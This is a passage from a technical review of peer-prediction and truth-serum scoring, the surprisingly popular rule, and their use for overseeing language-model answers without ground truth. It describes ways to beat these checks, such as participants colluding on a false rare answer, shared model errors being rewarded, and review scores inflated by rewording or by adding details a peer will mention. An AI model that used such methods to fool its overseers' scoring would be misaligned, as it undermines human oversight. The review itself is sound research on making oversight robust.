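Participants who look do best by reporting honestly, if they expect their peers to do so. Those who know only the public record earn 1 on average whatever they say, so the overseer can subtract 1 from every payment to bring their average to 0. Again, an answer earns nothing extra just for being rare. The scheme requires only that observing an answer raises its probability by a larger factor than that of any other answer, so people can draw different inferences from the same observation.

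But participants can also coordinate. If everyone reports a fault without looking, every pair matches and each participant earns 1/0.1 = 10, while honest participants average 1.22. This is an equilibrium, because a lone honest participant who reported no fault would match nobody and earn nothing. Paying more for unusual answers is meant to stop participants from repeating the common view, but it also makes the rarest answer the most profitable one for a group to agree on, even when it is false.

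Updating the public record reduces the profit. If 10 of the record's 100 reports claim a fault and 100 more people then claim one, the fault's share rises from 10% to 55% and the payment for matching on it falls from 10 to 1.82. But by then the record is badly wrong. Faltings and colleagues accept some dishonest reports as "helpful". When participants know that the record understates an answer, they may all give that answer regardless of what they saw, which moves the record toward the true share. The researchers' proof that the record ends up accurate assumes that participants know where the record is wrong, that each takes part only once, and that they don't collude.

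A variant calculates R from reports on many similar questions in the same round. If participants report a fault in every product, R becomes 1 and each earns only 1, the same as someone who didn't inspect the products. The variant resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's remedy of subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Faltings and colleagues also report practical tests. On Swissnoise, a public forecasting site, they randomly assigned users to a prediction market or the peer truth serum, and the two were about equally accurate. On Mechanical Turk, workers who had done several tasks where the correct answer was 100 tended to overestimate when the next correct answer was 50, and a bonus for uncommon answers removed this bias.

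### Experiments with truth-serum payments

Weaver and Prelec tested the original serum by asking people which names, brands and technical terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers knew any claim to recognise them was false. In the first experiment, with 133 people, they told some participants that the scoring rewarded honesty, and they paid $25 to the top-scoring third of that group. In the other groups, they paid $25 to a random third. Some participants in each condition also earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognised.

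| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Random bonus | 58% | 20% |
| Random bonus, plus 10 cents per item | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum, plus 10 cents per item | 57% | 14% |

The serum reduced false claims without much affecting true ones, even when participants had a reason to exaggerate. Participants paid by the serum alone scored −0.99 on average when they claimed to recognise an invented item and +0.34 when they said they didn't recognise it.

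When Weaver and Prelec applied the formula to the group that received 10 cents per item and no truth-serum payment, the result reversed. Claiming to recognise an invented item scored +0.23, and denying it scored +0.08. Participants had exaggerated but had not predicted how much others would, so false answers were surprisingly common. The unpredicted contrarians above exposed the same weakness, so an overseer can't safely use the score to judge answers that another incentive has already distorted.

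The serum also can't correct sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of those paid by the serum alone said they recognised the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% said they recognised a third *Sister Act* film that was never made. Weaver and Prelec think many of them really believed the term and the film existed, because both resemble real ones.

Participants in the first experiment might have responded to the promise that honesty would pay rather than to the payments themselves. In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec therefore gave 27 people no explanation and only showed them, after each item, what each answer paid. False recognition fell as the survey went on, and in the last quarter it was significantly lower than in an earlier group that received a fixed payment. This experiment is the closest of these to training an AI system by reward, but its payments came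 from a fixed list based on earlier participants' scores. It therefore shows that people can learn from payments that favour honesty, but not that the answers of a group learning together would produce such payments.

In a fourth experiment, two groups earned money for each item they claimed to recognise. People who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those who also received truth-serum payments. In a fifth, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to a US arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding truth-serum payments to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%.

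Prelec and two co-authors used the serum in a 2012 survey that asked 5,964 psychologists at major US universities whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. Of these, 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the reward was a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice, and in one group the size of the donation depended on the respondent's truth-serum score. More people in that group admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted (22.5% against 15.6%) and to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted (35.0% against 27.0%). More also admitted to falsifying data (1.7% against 0.6%), but neither this difference nor those for the other seven practices met the study's threshold for significance.

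The researchers could not check these answers, though few psychologists have a reason to confess falsely. Respondents read that the formula rewarded truthful answers and that they did not need to understand how it worked. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method. The survey therefore tests the effect of this message at least as much as that of the payments.

Later studies of opinions have been less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that the serum changed people's answers on topics such as free will and torture. They planned for about 700 participants in four groups and committed to their analysis in advance. Answers under the serum did not differ significantly from those of people paid a flat fee. They also found weak evidence that merely asking people to predict others' answers changes their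 own, which could explain some of the serum's apparent effects elsewhere.

Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the serum to make people more willing to admit to unpopular views. Instead, average agreement was lower under the serum (about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50) than among people paid a flat fee (25). Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to build trust in the scheme, made no difference.

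Neville and Williams suggest that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they knew someone would score them. But they accept that some of the statements may have been less unpopular than they assumed, in which case lower agreement could have been more honest. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations because there was no known truth to check the answers against. Researchers did have a known truth in Weaver and Prelec's study, which used invented items, and in a large 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, which used coin flips and dice rolls. Neville and Williams cite the 2017 study as a success for the serum. The best evidence that the payments make people more honest therefore comes from questions on which researchers could have detected lies without the payments.

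## Choosing the surprisingly popular answer in human and AI crowds

The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose one answer for the whole group. Each respondent votes and predicts how the others will vote, and the rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted. The rule doesn't reward respondents, so by itself it gives them no reason to be honest or careful. An overseer might use it when a crowd has already answered a question, nobody can check the answers, and a minority may know something the majority doesn't.

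### Two worlds in which most people vote yes

Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, perhaps because they know only that it is a large, historic city in the state. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. A majority vote gives each person's answer equal weight, so it gets the question wrong.

Prelec and colleagues explain their remedy with two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia isn't the capital and 60% of people vote yes. In the other, it is the capital and 90% vote yes. The majority says yes in both, so the majority answer can't be used to tell which world is actual. Respondents know the two percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote of 60% is lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

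If the two worlds seem equally likely before anyone votes, Bayes' rule gives the exact predictions. People who vote yes think there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and predict that 78% of people will vote yes. People who vote no put that chance at 20% and predict that 66% will vote yes.

| World | Actual yes vote | Average predicted yes vote | Majority verdict | Surprisingly popular answer |
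|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is not the capital | 60% | 73% | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia is the capital | 90% | 77% | Yes | Yes |

The rule doesn't automatically favour the minority, because it would agree with the majority if Philadelphia were the capital. Much as the example requires, real respondents who voted yes on the Philadelphia question expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who voted no expected to be outnumbered. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains why this should be common: "In the majority of cases the expert knows what the non-expert will think."

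### Why confidence is not enough

Giving confident votes more weight, a more familiar way to help an informed minority, would not have worked on the Philadelphia question, where people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that this method can fail even when every respondent reasons perfectly. They compare a model of the Philadelphia question with a model of a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

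| | Philadelphia (correct answer: no) | Columbia (correct answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, so any formula that uses only those must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The predictions differ because respondents have different expectations about how people would vote if the correct answer were reversed. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would vote yes, compared with only 17% if Columbia were not.

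Prelec and colleagues prove that, with ideal respondents, the rule always selects the best answer given the crowd's evidence. That answer can still be false if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. The rule also tolerates some failures of reasoning. For example, people who find the prediction too hard and say 50:50 only move the result closer to a majority vote.

Dishonest predictions are a more serious problem. Suppose 60% vote yes and everyone honestly predicts that 65% will, so "no" wins. If a fifth of the respondents want "yes" to win and predict 0% instead, the average prediction falls to 52% and "yes" wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying respondents according to the truth serum, which penalises false predictions.

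The rule can also fail when nearly everyone knows the answer. If respondents predict that 97% will vote for the correct answer but 5% carelessly choose the wrong one, the wrong answer gets more votes than the predicted 3%, so the rule selects it. Ideal respondents would allow for carelessness in their predictions, but real ones may not. Random dissent has the same effect, so an overseer who applies the rule to AI systems trained to disagree could select an answer that a few systems gave only because of that training over one that almost all of them know is correct.

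### Tests on people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, which covered US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items where respondents also reported their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

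The surprisingly popular rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On 81% of the general-knowledge items, the average predicted vote share was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When a crowd predicts an even split, an answer needs about half the votes to be surprisingly popular, so the rule rarely overturns a majority.

In the art study, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a bias in the voting. Respondents know that expensive paintings are rare, so someone who sees an unfamiliar one reasonably guesses a low price. Each vote reflects this common knowledge, and a majority vote counts it many times. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50%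 to about 25%. Averaging honest forecasts also overcounts common knowledge, which is why exaggerating the forecasts can make the average more accurate.

Someone could already have known the answers to all these questions, or at least estimated them from experience, but in sport and politics nobody knows the outcome when the crowd votes. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) applied the rule to the 256 games of a National Football League season. The paper reported that the rule beat expert participants' majority and confidence-weighted votes, media experts and a statistical rating system. Lee, Danileiko and Vi later disclosed in a corrigendum that, because of a coding error, some analyses had used the wrong predictions and confidence ratings for participants who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the league.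 The original ranking of the methods is therefore not reliable evidence for the rule.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, committed to their analyses in advance and tested the rule on predictions of football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. Among people whose expertise they had measured objectively, the rule did only slightly better than other ways of combining votes. One would expect a smaller gain for predictions, because no minority can know the outcome in advance the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Experts may still have better evidence than the majority, but it is weaker than the evidence people can have for an established fact.

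Small studies can also miss a real advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated crowds of ideal respondents who were individually right 75% of the time. Majority vote was right 86% of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule was almost infallible in large crowds. Yet with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the rule's advantage over majority vote was statistically significant in only 40% of simulated studies.

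### One model's surprisingly likely answers

An early test on language models used a single model instead of a crowd. In *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, Goel (2023) compared the probability a model assigned to an answer after the question with the probability it assigned to the same answer after only a question mark, and chose the answer with the highest ratio of the first to the second. The probability without the question stands in for the crowd's prediction because it is high for phrases that are common regardless of the question.

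Goel tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, the most probable answer was right 34% of the time and the surprisingly likely one was right 58% of the time. The switch corrected 313 answers and made 120 correct answers wrong.

This result may not show hidden knowledge, because the benchmark favours any method that avoids popular answers. Each question lists 7.6 possible answers on average, of which 3.47 are acceptable, so choosing at random would be right roughly 46% of the time, more often than choosing the most probable answer. Goel also took a shortlist of the most probable answers and chose the one that was least probable without the question. Accuracy rose to as much as 66% as the shortlist grew, although Goel notes that with a very long shortlist the method almost ignores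 the question. A model can therefore do well on TruthfulQA largely by preferring unusual answers, without using what it knows about the subject.

### Polling models about each other

A closer test of the original rule asks models both to vote and to predict the vote. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, did this with five open models, from Google's small Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, on four sets of two-option questions:

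- 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 reading questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether a scenario makes sense
- 100 questions about events after the models' training

Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In separate prompts, it estimated what percentage of language models would give each answer, or stated its confidence. The table averages the results of polling each model separately at the higher temperature. The Com2Sense row covers four models.

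| Questions | Average single answer | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20% | 19% | 16% | 19% |
| BoolQ | 72% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Com2Sense | 64% | 46% | 46% | 50% |
| Future events | 51% | 50% | 51% | 50% |

No rule for choosing among the polled answers helped consistently, even though polling took 25 times as much compute as asking once. The surprisingly popular rule did better than majority vote on Com2Sense, but both did much worse there than a single answer. Combining different models didn't reliably help either.

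In the study, choosing the answer that was *less* popular than predicted, the reverse of the rule, was right on 28 of the 35 expert questions (80%). Every question had two options, so this only means that the original rule was right 20% of the time. By the averages in the table, reversing a plain majority vote would have done equally well. Models probably do so much worse than a coin toss on Humanity's Last Exam because its makers removed questions that leading models could answer. An overseer could benefit from the reversal only by knowing in advance that the crowd was usually wrong. On BoolQ, the same reversal would have been right only about 26% of the time.

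The study's results for individual models contradict one of its appendices, which states that the surprisingly popular rule brings large gains on Humanity's Last Exam and lowers accuracy on BoolQ. The rule scored between 8% and 29% on the exam's expert questions, depending on the model, and was about level with majority vote on BoolQ. The main text is consistent with these results. So is the summary of the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which concludes that polling models usually doesn't make their answers more truthful.

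In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Shuo Liu tested the surprisingly popular rule and several versions of the truth-serum score on 871 code-review items, with four language models as voters. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote, a statistically significant gap. The pattern was the same on another 150 questions from general benchmarks.

In a crowd of four, the rule can easily overturn a correct majority. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time and expects 90% of the votes to go to the correct answer. If three models vote for the correct answer and one votes for a wrong one, the correct answer gets 75% of the vote, less than the expected 90%, so the rule chooses the wrong answer.

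### Estimating predictions from past answers

An overseer can also estimate how models would predict one another's answers without asking them for predictions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* by counting how often each pair of models gave the same answer over a whole set of questions. If model 1 chooses option A on 80% of the questions where model 2 does, then model 2's vote for A counts as a prediction that model 1 has an 80% chance of choosing A.

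They prove that if models' errors are independent once the truth is known, this version of the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead than majority vote does. In their example, two models are always right and two toss a coin. When both coin-tossers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The two models that are always right always agree, so each one's vote predicts the other's. The correct answer is therefore predicted to get 2.33 votes, but it gets only 2, so the rule rejects it. Over all cases, majority vote is right 87.5% of the time if ties are settled at random, and the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time.

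On the Philadelphia question, the informed voters expected to be outnumbered, which showed that they knew something others did not. In Ai and colleagues' example, an informed model's vote predicts that other models will agree, and the surprisingly popular rule counts this predicted agreement against the correct answer.

Their remedy, *inverse surprising popularity*, keeps the votes but replaces each prediction with the one the opposite vote would have implied. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead reversed the final verdict. In the example, the correct answer is now expected to get only 1.67 votes, so it wins with 2.

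They also weight votes by accuracy. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, the best weight for its vote is

ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)]

For yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and models that are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time get 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The best model therefore decides the result unless the other three all oppose it. Without an answer key, the overseer has to estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree.

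Ai and colleagues tested these rules on preferences between two chatbot responses (UltraFeedback), on four-option exam questions (MMLU), and on whether women in India would listen to a health message (ARMMAN). The table gives the accuracy of four of the stronger models they used, including GPT-4o.

| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
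| Surprisingly popular | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, the plain surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority vote in all 16 on MMLU and in 12 on ARMMAN. But on UltraFeedback it did better in 15. Ties may largely explain this. Four voters often split evenly between two options, and majority vote then picks one at random, while the other rules can use the pattern of agreement to decide.

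These results don't settle whether models can foresee a popular mistake. Ai and colleagues shuffled the options, so a label such as "A" meant nothing in itself, and they estimated the predictions from the models' agreement across all the questions. Such a prediction can therefore reflect that two models usually agree, but not that most models will choose Philadelphia on this question. The improvement from weighting comes mainly from identifying the better models. On MMLU, an overseer who already knew which model was best would have done better using that model alone.

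### Correlated errors

Pooling answers helps when respondents make different mistakes, because they then tend to cancel out. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) analysed 767,520 answers from language models and found that equal weighting works best when models are similarly accurate but make different errors. When one model in a pair was much better, as in a test on digital forensics, pooling helped only if the weaker model's weight was between about a twelfth and a sixth.

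*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation costs. In its model, each answer depends on an influence common to all the models, such as a misleading question, and on an influence specific to one model. The correlation ρ measures how much of the variation is common. If each model is right with probability α, an unlimited number of them will produce a wrong majority with probability

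Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Error of an unlimited crowd |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 0.75 | 16.6% |
| 1.00 | 20.0% |

With no correlation, an unlimited crowd would make no errors, but at a correlation of 0.5 it still makes more than half as many as a single model. No rule based only on the votes does better than majority vote in this setup, so an overseer needs information beyond the votes to recover the truth.

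Language models' errors on real questions can be highly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed independently among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't show that any model had good reason to give the correct answer, or that voting discarded something the group knew.

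The mistakes often resemble the one about Philadelphia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions built in six different ways. In one design, models chose a popular but wrong option 66% of the time. When they erred in that design on items where they knew the answer, they chose an option more popular than the correct one 99.8% of the time. A correction applied when the models answered, without retraining, raised the accuracy of all 22, by up to 54.1 percentage points. This suggests that the models held knowledge they weren't using. It also casts doubt on Ai and colleagues' explanation of their results, that language models have less of the systematic bias that the surprisingly popular rule exploits in human crowds.

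Ai and colleagues' data include such shared mistakes. On 13,886 of the 109,820 MMLU questions, at least two of the four stronger models chose the same wrong option, so the correct answer could at best tie for the most votes. Accuracy weighting did best on these questions but was right on only 24.8%, compared with 18.7% for inverse surprising popularity and 17.2% for majority vote.

### Agreement about random strings

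Models might agree because they know the same facts, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran a control in which knowledge could not help. They gave different models random strings of characters and asked for outputs as random as possible. The models' outputs were correlated, although shared knowledge alone would have produced only chance agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the correlation to tendencies that the models acquired in similar training.

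The control shows that agreement can arise without knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions arises this way. Peer prediction would also reward this kind of agreement, just as it would reward graders who agree because they all judge essays only by length.

Asking one model many times adds even less independent information, because 25 answers from one model are more like one person answering 25 times than 25 people answering once. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared each model's most common answers at the two temperatures and found that they differed in only 2.9% of cases.

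### No minority that foresees the mistake

The surprisingly popular rule can work even when errors are correlated, because it was designed for crowds in which most people make the same mistake. But it needs a minority who know the answer and expect the others to get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give the example of a crowd asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 80% who think it is predict a 95% yes vote, while the 20% who know it isn't predict 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% vote yes, so the rule selects "no" because it is more popular than predicted.

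Now suppose the informed 20% still know the answer but assume that nearly everyone else does too.

| Yes vote predicted by those who know the answer | Average predicted yes vote | Actual yes vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 80% | No (correct) |
| 5% | 77% | 80% | Yes (wrong) |

The informed voters have the same knowledge and cast the same votes in both rows, but in the second row the rule selects the majority's wrong answer. In this crowd, the correct answer wins only if the informed voters predict that more than 20% of the crowd will vote yes.

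Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not reliably find such a minority in their crowds of models. The models predicted the vote well, and much better than they judged whether their own answers were right. But the rule relies on the uninformed majority overestimating its own support. If every model predicts the vote accurately, whether or not it knows the answer, the actual and predicted shares are nearly equal, and the small remaining difference is weak evidence of which answer is right. In the experiments, the surprisingly popular answer tended to be right on some sets of questions and wrong on others.

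Liu gives related reasons for the failure on code review. The models had learned from much of the same text, so their errors were not independent, and their stated confidence did not reflect a consistent set of beliefs. Liu also notes that the models were not trying to maximise a truth-serum score. This matters more when the score is used to reward answers than when it is used to choose between them, and it need not be true during training, where Mytsyk and colleagues used the score as the reward.

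The evidence covers mostly small or older models, and newer ones might be better at recognising when other models will be wrong. To test this, an overseer would need to find questions that most models get wrong and a few get right for good reasons, then ask those few what they expect the others to answer. A model that answered correctly and predicted that most others would answer differently would show the same pattern as the Philadelphia voters.

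### Using surprise to measure doubt

Predictions about other models may be more useful for deciding how far to trust an answer than for choosing one. In Liu's tests, every truth-serum method was better calibrated than majority vote, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy that was 21 to 32% smaller. Liu suggests that the methods pull extreme scores toward the middle, which slightly lowers accuracy but reduces overconfidence. For example, when four models with the same blind spot all agree, counting votes gives 100% confidence, which is too high.

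An overseer who has data on past outcomes can also learn from disagreement between models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a small neural network and a simpler statistical model to combine language models' probabilities. Both had better Brier scores than any individual language model or standard pooling method. When Douven searched for simple formulas that reproduced the network's behaviour, the simplest useful one depended only on how much the language models disagreed.

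However, past outcomes can mislead an overseer about which models to trust. Douven found a gap of 35.8% between leading cloud models and smaller local ones, but it shrank to 8.9% on questions whose outcomes became known only after all the models' training had ended. Much of the larger models' apparent skill may therefore have come from memorized answers.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose using predicted agreement as a warning that models may share a mistake. The overseer would then look up evidence, run a tool or ask a person. Agreement alone would be a crude warning, since models also agree on easy questions that they get right. An overseer would still have to check some of the answers models agree on to learn for which kinds of question those answers tend to be wrong.

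## Subtracting what the overseer could have produced alone

Ordinary peer prediction rewards a model for everything its report shares with a peer's report, including facts the overseer already knows. Suppose an overseer asks two models, A and B, about a bridge. Three unrelated facts matter, and each is equally likely to be true or false, so each carries one bit. Both models have read the overseer's records, which show whether the bridge has fresh paint. Both have also read a sensor that shows whether the main cable is corroded. Only A has seen a photograph that shows whether a bolt is cracked.

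B's answers about the paint and the cable could form any of four equally likely pairs. A's report raises the probability of the actual pair from 1/4 to 1. Kong and Schoenebeck's mutual information payment, which has the same form as the score Qiu and colleagues use for language models, therefore gives A log₂ 4 = 2 bits, one of them for telling the overseer about the paint.

The correction is to include the overseer's own information, O, in both terms of the formula:

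log P(B's report | A's report, O) − log P(B's report | O)

The records already narrow B's answers to two possible pairs, so A's report raises the probability of the actual pair only from 1/2 to 1, and A receives a reward of 1 bit. On average, this reward equals the *conditional mutual information* of the two reports, written I(A;B|O), which measures the information the reports share beyond what O reveals.

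| Fact | Who knows it | Ordinary payment | Conditional payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh paint | Overseer, A and B | 1 bit | 0 |
| Corroded cable | A and B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Cracked bolt | A only | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 bits | 1 bit |

A now gets no reward for agreeing with the overseer or for disagreeing at random. If A answers the cable question by tossing a coin, its answer shares no information with B's.

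### A lone knower and a shared mistake

A gets nothing for reporting the bolt under either reward, because B's report is the only check and B knows nothing about the bolt. A would get the same reward if it lied about the bolt or left it out, and if examining the photograph takes any effort, A does better to skip the examination. These rewards therefore don't depend on knowledge that only one model holds.

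They also reward shared error as much as shared knowledge. Suppose the cable sensor is broken and shows "corroded" or "sound" at random. Both models still read it and agree, so A still earns 1 bit, although neither report contains any information about the cable. No formula based on the reports and records can fix this, because every combination of them is exactly as likely with the broken sensor as with a working one, so the average payment must be the same.

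Subtracting the overseer's knowledge can make errors a larger part of the reward. With the broken sensor, half of the ordinary reward is for a true fact, the paint, but the conditional reward is entirely for the mistake.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) analyses the extreme form of this problem, in which every participant sees the same irrelevant signal without effort. The broken sensor is such a signal, as is essay length in the earlier grading example.

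### Paying separately for harder judgments

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposed conditional payments to stop easy judgments from crowding out harder ones. Its example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects their answer to be compared with most people's has a reason to say Florida too.

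Their scheme assumes that experts know what less informed people will say, as the informed voters do in the Philadelphia example. Participants give both their easy and their considered judgments, and the scheme pays for each level separately, after subtracting what a peer's easier judgments already reveal.

In their peer-grading example, an essay's quality matches the standard of its writing 80% of the time, and its length is unrelated to both. Graders are always right about length, right about writing 90% of the time, and right about quality 70% of the time. Under an ordinary payment for all the information graders have in common, a grader who judges all three earns 0.9305 nats, and one who skips quality earns 0.9190, only 1.2% less. Once the scheme subtracts the peer's judgments of length and writing, the first grader earns 0.0115 nats for information about quality and the second earns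 0.0041. The second grader still earns something because their own judgment of the writing is a clue to the quality.

Careful grading now earns 2.8 times as much, but both amounts are tiny, so the overseer must scale them up by a large factor. Suppose judging quality takes 5 units of effort and judging only the writing takes 2. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the cheapest adequate scheme pays about 424 units per nat for quality and 0.56 for writing, which gives a careful grader 5 units in total. At that rate, overestimating the shared information by 0.01 nats would add 4.2 units, nearly doubling the payment.

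### Scoring reviews beyond the abstract

The same idea can apply to free text if a language model supplies the probabilities. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored reviews of scientific papers by how well each one helped a model predict another reviewer's text. In one version, the model also saw the paper's abstract, so a review that only restated the abstract added nothing. Another model first rewrote all the reviews in a standard format to avoid rewarding a shared writing style.

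They tested this on 300 papers submitted to the 2020 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. In 500 comparisons, they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and measured how far the score fell. The two versions of the score use different scales, so the last column of the table converts each result into an estimate of how often the human review scored higher. The conversion assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly did.

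| Replacement | Abstract subtracted? | Average fall in score | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 10.0 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 9.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.9 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 5.4 | 64% |

Subtracting the abstract made the scores better at separating human reviews from GPT-4's, but the scores were still a poor guide to any single review. The test also assumes that the human reviews were better. Because the score compares each review with a human one, a sound criticism that only GPT-4 made would have received no credit, as with A's answer about the bolt.

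Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used a similar score to rank language models as reviewers, and found that the ranking depended on what they subtracted. When they subtracted nothing, or only the abstract, several large models scored higher than human reviewers. When they also subtracted a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat the authors' points, while people tend to leave them out.

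They also compared their score with a more common method, asking GPT-4o to judge each review directly. On about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded, GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.54 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.48 for the score that subtracts an abstract and 0.43 for the one that doesn't. But GPT-4o's ratings were easier to inflate. When the researchers replaced real ICLR reviews with ones that a model had written from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the score fell by 0.57 with the abstract subtracted and by 0.19 without.

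Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some human-written reviews. If GPT-4o had written all the reviews used for comparison, it might unfairly rank first, because the score would reward its own habits and mistakes.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

Later work confirms that models are unreliable when they judge reviews directly. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 measures based on such judgments on 4,044 rewrites of 674 human reviews. The rewrites changed the wording but kept the meaning, and many of the measures gave scores that depended partly on how well a review was presented rather than how good it was.

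In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) instead ask a model whether two responses are about the same source. The score is the share of genuine pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% of genuine pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. A vague response that would fit any source gets a low score, because the model can't tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones.

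Robertson and Koyejo tested whether pairs of faithful responses scored higher than pairs in which one response was careless or manipulated. The faithful pairs scored higher 70 to 77% of the time in translation and summarisation, but only 54% of the time for ICLR reviews, where chance would be 50% in each case.

This method subtracts what is common to all sources, not what the overseer knows about a particular one. In the bridge example, A would still earn credit for mentioning the paint, because that detail helps show that A and B are describing the same bridge. Robertson and Koyejo also acknowledge that a model could raise its score by adding details its peer is likely to mention, whether or not they are useful, but they did not test this.

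*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) refines the method by splitting the peer's text into statements. A model checks whether the response supports each one, and the score is the response's support for these statements minus its support for statements about an unrelated source. On seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, a model's direct judgments agreed best with human ratings, but rewriting a response without adding information could raise the score that the model gave it. The statement-based score was the most resistant to such rewriting.

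The paper also proves that if the score's average error is never more than ε, rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. The proof assumes that the response and the peer's text are independent once the source is known, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the two share.

### Detecting copied model answers

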